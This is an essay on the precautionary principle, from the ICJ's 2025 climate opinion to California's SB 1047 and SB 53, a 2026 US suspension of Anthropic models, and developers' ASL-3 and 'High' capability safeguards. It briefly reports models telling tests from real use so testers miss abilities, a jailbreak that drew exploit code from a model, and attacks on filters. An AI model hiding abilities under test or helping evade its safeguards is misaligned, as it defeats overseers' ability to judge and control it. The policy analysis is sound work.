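In March 2023 the UN General Assembly, led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, asked the ICJ what international law requires of states on climate change. Its 15 judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. An advisory opinion is not binding, but governments and other courts usually treat it as an authoritative statement of the law.

In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the judges quoted Rio Principle 15 and added that, under Articles 2 and 3.3 of the climate convention, states "should also" take precautionary measures under the related climate treaties. They kept the convention's weak verb, "should", and treated precaution as a guide to interpreting binding rules.

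The Paris Agreement requires every country to submit a national emissions plan that reflects its "highest possible ambition". If a government chooses a weak target because scientists disagree about how fast the ice sheets will melt, a judge who interprets this duty in light of Article 3.3 can reject that reason. The judge can then find that the plan falls short of the Paris Agreement, but could not find a breach of Article 3.3 alone.

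The ICJ also found that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement incorporate precaution by reference, though neither mentions it. For Kyoto, the court relied on the line "Being guided by Article 3" in the preamble, which the negotiators had used in 1997 to avoid a debate about principles.

The opinion also offers a rough test of whether including precaution in the convention mattered. The Rio Declaration contains both precaution, in Principle 15, and the polluter pays principle, in Principle 16. In 1992 the island states got a precaution clause into the climate convention but failed to get the polluter pays principle included. In 2025 the judges accepted precaution as part of the applicable law and left out polluter pays, partly because no climate treaty contains it. The comparison is imperfect, because Principle 16 has weaker wording and precaution had more support in earlier decisions.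 Still, the clause probably made it easier for the judges to accept precaution.

### Precaution as part of due diligence

The more important passages concern customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty. This law requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment, and the ICJ held that the duty covers the climate. It is a duty of due diligence, meaning that a state must make the effort that can reasonably be expected of it but does not have to guarantee success. For example, if a factory leaks poison into a shared river, the government has probably breached the duty if it never employed any inspectors, but may not have if the factory was well inspected.

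How much a state must do depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what the state can afford. Similarly, in the two-period example of acting now or waiting, a higher probability of harm or greater damage strengthens the case for acting. The judges gave no formula, but they called the standard for climate change "stringent". Rich countries have to do more than poor ones, and the cost of a technology can be crucial to whether a state must use it.

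Precaution affects how much evidence a state needs before it has to respond to a risk. In 1941, after fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farms in Washington State, an arbitral tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury. The ICJ adopted a much lower threshold from a 2011 opinion on seabed mining by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Under that threshold, a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

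Suppose a government wants to let a company drain a peat swamp to grow oil palms. One survey suggests that the drained peat could release a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over fifty years, while another finds only a thin layer of peat. The first survey is probably a plausible indication of risk, so the government may not ignore it. It also cannot protect itself by refusing to fund more research, because the United Nations text requires it to seek the scientific information needed to judge the danger. The government may still approve part of the project after a proper assessment. The World Court's opinion does not specify how many hectares it must leave undrained.

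This is still weak precaution, but it has a firmer legal basis than Article 3.3, which is only a recommendation. A government that ignores plausible signs of serious environmental harm may have broken customary law.

### The Law of the Sea Tribunal's opinion of 2024

The full International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had given a climate opinion on 21 May 2024, at the request of a commission of small island states. It applied the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution. It found that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution because they warm the oceans and make them more acidic.

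The law of the sea convention does not mention precaution. The tribunal found it implicit in the definition of marine pollution, which includes substances that are only "likely" to cause harm. It concluded that states "must apply" the precautionary approach when they regulate these emissions if scientific certainty is lacking. The ICJ was milder, holding that precaution "guides" states in determining the conduct required.

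The practical difference may be small, because both courts treated precaution as part of due diligence and called the standard stringent. But the tribunal's wording is more useful to a claimant. An island state could use it to argue that a government that did nothing about an uncertain threat to coral reefs had failed to apply precaution. The state would not first have to work out how a guiding principle changes another duty.

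### Countries outside the convention

In 1992 the United States obtained changes to Article 3 to keep the article's principles from becoming evidence of customary law. Those changes seem to have had some effect. When the ICJ explained the role of precaution in customary law, it relied on Rio Principle 15 and the 2011 seabed opinion, and cited Article 3.3 only as a further reference.

Precaution is still part of customary law despite the changes. The judges rejected the argument that the climate treaties displace other rules, so a country that leaves the convention keeps its customary duty to prevent harm. A state outside the treaties also has the burden of showing that its policies meet that duty. In the ICJ's view, the United States will therefore still have to take plausible climate risks into account after it leaves, and it will no longer be able to cite compliance with the treaty to show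 that it meets the duty.

Enforcing this would be difficult. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1986, so another country would need a different legal basis to sue it there.

### Custom, general principle or aid to interpretation

Lawyers have debated since the early 1990s whether the precautionary principle is a rule of customary law. Owen McIntyre and Thomas Mosedale argued in 1997 that it had become one, as did Arie Trouwborst in 2002. Judge Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, wrote in a 1995 ICJ dissent that precaution "may now be" a customary principle. India's Supreme Court went further in 1996, treating precaution as part of Indian law and placing the burden of proof on the developer.

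Daniel Bodansky and other sceptics replied that governments do not apply precaution consistently and that its versions differ too much to form a single rule. The texts compared earlier support the second point, since the World Charter for Nature would stop activities that Rio Principle 15 would allow. In the 1990s the United States told the World Trade Organization (WTO), in a dispute over beef treated with hormones, that precaution was an approach, not a rule of international law. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges declined to decide the question.

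A second view is that precaution is a general principle of law, which does not need the same proof of state practice. Antônio Cançado Trindade, a Brazilian judge at the ICJ, defended this view in a 2010 separate opinion in a case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. He regretted that his colleagues had not recognised the principle more clearly. The majority had said only that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty between the two countries, and that it did not reverse the burden of proof.

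The most modest view is that precaution helps judges interpret other rules. Hilary Charlesworth, an Australian judge, took this view in a 2014 separate opinion on Japanese whaling, arguing that courts should read environmental treaties in light of precaution wherever possible.

The 2025 opinion is closest to Charlesworth's position. The judges listed precaution under "other principles", separately from the duties they had identified as customary law. But they agreed that it is an integral part of due diligence, which customary law does require, so a state that disregards a plausible climate risk can be in breach whatever the principle's own legal status. That status matters more where no duty to prevent environmental harm applies, as in the claim that precaution binds states on AI. It also matters to anyone who wants the principle to reverse the burden of proof, because that would require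 a stronger rule than the one the ICJ adopted.

### Whether precaution still matters when the science is strong

The World Court described the risk of significant harm to the climate as "indisputably established" and found that emissions were already causing such harm. One objection is that precaution has therefore become redundant, since a rule about acting without full certainty adds little when nobody in court disputes the danger. Under the opinion, the duty of due diligence becomes more demanding when the evidence is strong, so the stringent standard owes more to the certainty of the science than to precaution. Urgenda's success also depended heavily on facts that the state had accepted.

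The objection is right that the threat exists, but governments still have to make many decisions under uncertainty. The IPCC's range for warming from doubled carbon dioxide is still 2 to 5°C, and scientists do not know exactly where the tipping points are. A government that plans for 2°C will build different sea walls and close its coal plants at a different time from one that plans for 5°C.

The remedies are uncertain too. The Dutch judges used precaution most effectively when they considered whether the ordered cut would work and whether future carbon removal could replace it. The ICJ added that states must be prudent in using technologies that create further risks. That could apply to solar geoengineering, where a government might otherwise treat the urgency of climate change as reason enough to ignore the dangers.

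Later decisions suggest that judges still turn to more specific duties first. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Norway's decision to let companies search for oil in the Barents Sea. It held that governments must properly assess the emissions from burning the oil before they allow production. It found no violation, because Norway could still do this later. In January 2026 the district court in The Hague found that the Dutch state had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change. That ruling, like the later Urgenda judgments, rested on the European Convention on Human Rights.

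## AI laws and proposals made before the risk is proved

The World Court treated precaution as part of the duty to prevent environmental harm. Since 2023, lawmakers, scientists and campaigners have made similar arguments about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They have less agreement to build on than the climate negotiators had.

The dispute is mainly about two catastrophic risks. One is misuse, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

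*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report has a role like the IPCC's, with an advisory panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations.

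The evidence is stronger for misuse. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Nobody knows how much the difficulty of obtaining materials would still hinder novices.

Bengio and colleagues concluded from research published before December 2025 that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios but recommended monitoring the abilities that could lead to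 them.

In 1990 the IPCC's scientists were certain that emissions would warm the planet but unsure by how much. AI researchers still disagree about whether loss of control is a realistic danger. A rule worded like Article 3.3 would not settle that disagreement, because it applies only where there is a threat.

### SB 1047

California's legislature passed a bill on these risks, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that few if any models had reached by then. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Critical harm also included comparable harm from a model acting with little human oversight.

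A developer would have had to:

- write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down fully, all before training began;
- assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent it;
- withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

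*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes a legislative analysis that described the targets of California's SB 1047 as models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". Supporters thought this was the right time to act. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said people had a history of waiting for technology to cause harm "and then wringing our hands". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, supported him.

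Opponents cited the same lack of evidence as a reason to wait. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, said the bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok".

### The veto

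Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He added that any California law had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

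Newsom's objection about size is a reason to write a different law, since a legislature can extend the law to small models if they are also dangerous. His demand for empirical evidence is closer to what Article 3.3 advises against. He cited the state of the evidence as one of several reasons for rejecting a protective measure, as George W. Bush did in his 2001 letter on power plants. Unlike Bush, Newsom promised to work on a replacement, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he had already enlisted experts to help.

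Some supporters of SB 1047 thought Newsom had exaggerated its burden. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. This describes much of the bill fairly but understates the duty to withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That duty could have allowed a court to overrule a company's own judgment about safety.

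### Lessons from tobacco and oil

The governor's experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They thought a state could act before harm was observed, since in their view forecasts, simulations and experience from other industries also count as evidence. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

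The experts used tobacco and fossil fuels as examples of what can go wrong when a company knows more than the public. Tobacco companies' own researchers found evidence that smoking was harmful, while the companies publicly said the question was open. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, but the company later emphasised the uncertainty of the science. In both industries, governments made decisions without some of the best evidence available. The experts therefore recommended that AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, and that the state protect whistleblowers, encourage outside testing and collect reports of incidents.

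The comparison with tobacco is limited because tobacco companies hid evidence about a product that was already killing large numbers of people, whereas an AI catastrophe has not happened and so has no effects to hide. But an AI company could hide a worrying test result, and disclosure rules would make that harder.

### SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model.

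| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care, set by law | The company's own published framework |
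| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not directly forbidden |
| Independent audit | Yearly | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The new law kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom accepted a size test much like the one he had criticised. More importantly, the state no longer set the safety standard. He may also have thought the evidence had improved, because companies had by then begun releasing models with extra safeguards against weapons misuse.

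If a company's testers could not tell whether a new model would help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent, SB 1047 would have required the company to take reasonable care to prevent this and to withhold the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable. The state could have challenged the company's decision in court. Under SB 53, the company must publish a summary of its assessment and follow its own framework, so it may release the model if the framework allows this when tests are inconclusive.

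SB 53 is closer to Article 3.3 than SB 1047 was in most respects. SB 53 and Article 3.3 both require or recommend some response to an unproved threat, let those who have to carry it out decide how strong it should be, and keep costs low. SB 1047 was closer in one respect, since it aimed directly at preventing harm, as the first sentence of Article 3.3 does, while SB 53 mostly produces information. But SB 1047 went well beyond Article 3.3 by forbidding some releases. Its standard of reasonable care resembles the due diligence that the World Court requires of states.

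SB 53 also separates two parts of the burden of proof. Developers must produce evidence about risk, but they do not automatically lose if that evidence is inconclusive. Article 3.3 does not specify who must produce evidence or who loses if it is inconclusive.

SB 53 probably had a modest immediate effect on the largest companies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly as voluntary commitments. The law allowed California to fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

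### Asking for evidence as a way to delay

Seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argued that demanding a lot of evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from getting it. AI companies choose what to disclose, fund much of the research and employ many of the researchers. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore tend to overlook risks that companies have not studied or do not want to discuss.

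"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with an AI system, from process rules, which govern how the developer works. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. The paper accepts that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but not process rules, because process rules produce the missing evidence. It lists 15 goals, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. SB 53 contains several of these.

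Article 3.3 does not make this distinction, but the distinction makes the article's rule about uncertainty more practical by identifying measures worth taking even if the threat turns out to be small. It also fits the two-period example of climate policy, in which a government could spend a little early to make a later response cheaper.

Casper and colleagues compared recent arguments about AI with older ones about tobacco and climate change. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer, arguing against climate action, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues put his statement next to a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and Lofgren's letter on SB 1047, and asked readers to guess which was which.

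The striking resemblance does not show that the AI sceptics are wrong. The doctor was resisting strong evidence, since the US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas Lofgren was describing a real gap in the evidence. People can also say "we need more evidence" about imaginary dangers, and a list of real dangers leaves those cases out.

Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticised did not oppose all regulation. Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 others had written in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers wanted "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues complained that the article did not list the ties of five authors, including Li, to AI and technology companies, although a later note acknowledged that some affiliations were missing. Yet a 2025 report that Li helped to lead recommended much the same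 disclosure rules as Casper and colleagues did. The two groups seem to disagree more about how urgent these rules are, and about whom to trust, than about which rules should come first.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more basic objection. Casper and colleagues quote them as saying that estimating the probability of catastrophe from AI is "not meaningful", because there are no past cases with which to calibrate the estimate. They therefore oppose basing policy on such estimates. They may be right that the estimates are unreliable, but Article 3.3 does not require a probability, and Stephen Gardiner's version of precaution is meant for cases in which nobody has a reliable one. A disclosure rule can be sensible whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 10%, but a ban on a useful technology is much harder to justify without some idea of the odds.

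Process rules have weaknesses too. Casper and colleagues call the harm from some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" but do not measure it. A company may run only the tests it expects to pass. And a legislature still has to decide which findings would justify stricter rules, or it could keep collecting reports indefinitely.

### Washington's restrictions in 2026

The federal government moved from discouraging regulation to restricting particular models within a few weeks. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony twelve days before the signing, after technology leaders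 objected that reviews would slow American companies in their race with China.

The order is formally voluntary. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains that security agencies are to build a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough for the framework to cover it. This is close to a process rule, because the government gets evidence before the model is released, although outsiders cannot check the test because it is secret.

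Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the newest models from the AI company Anthropic. Export controls normally restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad, but this restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

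The known evidence was narrow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* traces the order to a report from Amazon. Researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, supply code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the technique had not exposed any cyber capability unique to its Mythos models. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

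The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day with an improved filter for dangerous requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reports in *Fortune*.

Officials could defend the suspension as precaution. They knew the weakness had been demonstrated but not how much damage attackers could do with it, and a temporary suspension is easy to reverse. If criminals had been about to use the jailbreak against hospitals, for example, 19 days without the models would have done little harm by comparison.

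The cost clause of Article 3.3 counts against the order. Every customer lost access, including Americans the order did not cover, and a better filter eventually fixed the problem. A short deadline for fixing the filter might have given the same protection with much less disruption, unless the government had secret evidence of an immediate danger. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal tests or an agreed threshold of danger. It also said that the government's poor relations with Anthropic made the motive hard to judge.

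The legal basis was also doubtful. In 2025 the administration had cancelled a rule that would have put AI models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) under a specific export category, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

Officials soon influenced another release. OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted, but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing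 System* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

If companies now expect to need approval, the government has moved part of the burden of proof onto them without a law requiring it. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a formal licensing scheme that lacked support from Congress. An informal scheme can last longer because a company that complies has nothing to challenge.

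### A ban until scientists agree

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, would put the whole burden of proof on developers. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories include Hinton and Bengio.

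This is strong precaution because the activity itself stays illegal without scientific agreement. Suppose 70 out of 100 specialists think a planned system would be safe and 30 think it might escape control. Under a rule like Article 3.3, a government should not use their disagreement as a reason to postpone safeguards, but a company may still build the system. The statement would prohibit building it, because 70 out of 100 is hardly a broad consensus, and the ban would be permanent if the specialists never agreed.

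The World Charter for Nature has a similar rule for activities whose effects nobody fully understands. The statement is narrower, since developers could go on building less capable AI. Unlike the Charter, it would also let the public refuse superintelligence even if every specialist thought it was safe.

The best argument for such a ban is that if a superintelligent system escaped control, its developers might not be able to correct the mistake. Developers also know more about their systems than anyone else, so it makes sense to ask them for the evidence. A ban would give them a strong reason to pay for safety research, much as the Charter's rule would make the refrigerator company pay for its tests.

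However, the consensus might be impossible to reach. Scientists can test weaker models, but they may not know whether the results apply to a system that nobody has built. A government would also need to decide when an ordinary AI model had become a forbidden one. The statement does not specify how to measure this or who would decide.

### Lost benefits and rivals

Critics of early regulation stress what people would give up. The law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, thinks AI's benefits are substantial and certain, while experts do not agree that it poses an existential risk. He wants regulators to postpone rules on that risk until they know more. Article 3.3 rules out almost exactly this reasoning for climate change. The reasoning is stronger for AI, because benefits such as better medical treatment can also save lives, and Sunstein's objection to strong precaution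 applies to a ban that delays them.

The argument is much stronger against some measures than others. A ban on superintelligence could postpone new medicines for decades, while a report under SB 53 might take a few employees some weeks. A company that already assesses its models can publish a summary without slowing its research much, although CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, said that SB 1047 would have "stifled AI innovation".

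The other common objection is that rivals will not stop. RANE, a risk consultancy, argued that Washington's limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. The US Senate made a similar argument about developing countries before Kyoto. The problem may be worse for AI. One country's emissions cuts reduce warming slightly, provided that others do not emit more in response, but a country that gives up superintelligence gains only a year if another builds it a year later.

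That year could still be valuable if researchers used it to make the technology safer. It could also be harmful if the country that went ahead was more careless. A lasting ban would therefore need most of the leading AI countries to join and some way to check that they complied. Disclosure rules have less of this problem because they barely slow anyone down.

### Does international law already require action?

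Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI's existential risk. They reason that precaution is a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. In their view, it also helps define the right to life in human rights treaties, which requires states to protect people from private companies as well as from their own officials. They conclude that states must act against the risk of extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about it.

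To show that precaution extends beyond the environment, they cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, and European Union court judgments that applied precaution to public health. They add that environmental law was always partly about protecting people. They also recall a speech by Robert van Lierop of Vanuatu at the opening of the climate negotiations in February 1991. He said small islands could not wait for conclusive proof of climate change, because "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

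These examples show that governments have found precaution useful in other fields, but most of them do not establish a general duty. The trade agreement permits but does not require a country to restrict a product provisionally. EU judges were applying the EU's own treaties, which do not bind other states. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge contrary authorities in footnotes. One is a 2007 article in which Arie Trouwborst, a leading supporter of the principle, wrote that it applied only to the environment in general international law. The World Court's 2025 opinion does not establish a general duty either, because it concerns environmental harm.

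Human rights law offers a more promising route. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, even if nobody dies. That wording is not limited to pollution, but the committee endorsed precaution specifically when discussing the environment and climate change.

The European Court of Human Rights also requires states to regulate dangerous activities. In one case that Druzin and colleagues cite, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993 and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years earlier, so the danger was well understood. The judgment therefore supports a duty to act on a specific warning more strongly than a duty to act on a threat whose existence experts dispute.

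The claim is therefore more convincing for misuse than for loss of control. If tests show that a model may help people make a biological weapon, a government that ignores them is in quite a similar position to the authorities in Istanbul. For loss of control, Druzin and colleagues rely heavily on many experts' concern, citing a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. That may be enough to make the threat foreseeable, but no international court has decided the question.

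Druzin and colleagues also want developers to prove their products safe before selling them, though they concede that this reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. They derive a milder duty from existing cases, which requires states to assess the risks, pass laws to regulate the activity and supervise it, with some freedom to choose how. A government could plausibly meet much of that duty with a law like SB 53 if officials read the reports and acted on them.

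## AI developers' safeguards adopted before proof

SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so its effect depends heavily on what the developers put in them. Anthropic and OpenAI had written frameworks by the end of 2023, and in 2025 each company adopted safeguards against a danger it had not proved. Their reasoning was similar to that of Article 3.3, although the article applies to states, not companies.

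### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter protections for more dangerous models. Until May 2025, the company released every model under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included training models to refuse requests for help with weapons. A model needs ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

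On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard without determining that the model had reached the threshold for that standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard.

Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use tasks that resemble parts of the work. Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of these, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4 reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tested. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average,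 and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%.

These results left the main question open, because someone with a better plan may still be unable to make a weapon. The real process takes a long time, needs practical skill and often fails at one difficult step, and a written plan may not show whether a novice could get past that step. Anthropic added that a model's status takes longer to settle as the model approaches the threshold. The company released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the less strict ASL-2 standard because that model's improvements were more modest.

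Anthropic's policy went further than Article 3.3. According to the company's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model needs the higher standard if it has reached a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below one. If testers thought there was a 30% chance that a model had reached a threshold, Article 3.3 would only advise against using that uncertainty as a reason to delay protections, whereas Anthropic's rule would require the protections because of it.

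The rule may not have forced this decision. The same announcement describes the higher standard as one the policy "allows", and Anthropic had planned the step after launching Sonnet 3.7, partly to practise using the protections before it needed them.

### The measures and their cost

The main new safeguard was a set of filters. These are separate AI models that scan requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop long, step-by-step assistance, not single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also paid outsiders to report ways around the filters, and could exempt vetted organisations with a legitimate need for the blocked information.

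Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. If the limit were one megabyte a second, for example, copying a terabyte of weights would take almost 12 days, which would give staff time to notice. These controls address the less reversible danger, because Anthropic can switch off a model on its own computers but cannot recall a stolen copy.

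The main drawback for users was that the filters wrongly blocked some requests. Anthropic expected few such errors and described the extra computing as "moderate". *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, had reported that an earlier version reduced the success rate of simulated attempts to get around the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. That version also increased computing by about 24% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 per million ordinary requests.

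This precaution imposed a fairly small burden. Anthropic still released Opus 4, most users would never encounter the filters, and the company said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing a model with "High" capability. In biology, High means that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this but had chosen "a precautionary approach" and would treat it as High.

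The tests gave only weak evidence of a sudden increase in danger. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that ChatGPT Agent answered four out of ten questions correctly on a difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Ten questions are too few to show much. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, found that the model performed similarly to o3 and other past models on OpenAI's tests. However, o3 might already have been close to the threshold.

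*GPT Agent Is Standing By* recounts that OpenAI trained the agent to refuse some requests that could serve either medicine or weapons, and ran filters on every conversation. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, thought it would have been deeply irresponsible to release the model without such measures, even though nobody could be sure that it would enable a novice to do harm. The safeguards could deny a biologist a useful answer to a legitimate question about a pathogen, but they would not affect someone using the agent to book a flight.

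OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards under the framework. Senior management can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside scientists who considered the filters too weak or too strict had no right of appeal.

### What later evidence showed

By 2026 Anthropic had more reason to worry about biological weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had seen concerning results in its trials and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for such weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his statement. If this account is right, the early safeguards gave the company useful practice for a threat that became more credible.

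But the safeguards had not worked as planned. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its biological filters, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had introduced ASL-3 only 15 months before, so the gap covered much of that period. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons but still considered the risk low. An outside inspector might have found the gap sooner.

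OpenAI also applied this approach to cybersecurity. In December 2025 it was planning as though new models could reach High capability there too, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg news item. On 7 August 2026 it determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the next level, "Critical", and immediately required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools such as a web browser. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests had persuaded it that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

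This is the clearest case in which acting early proved right. If OpenAI had waited for the later tests, staff could have run a dangerous model with tools for another 25 days without the extra monitoring. The company could collect its evidence in weeks, while the IPCC's scientists in 1990 expected to need a decade or more.

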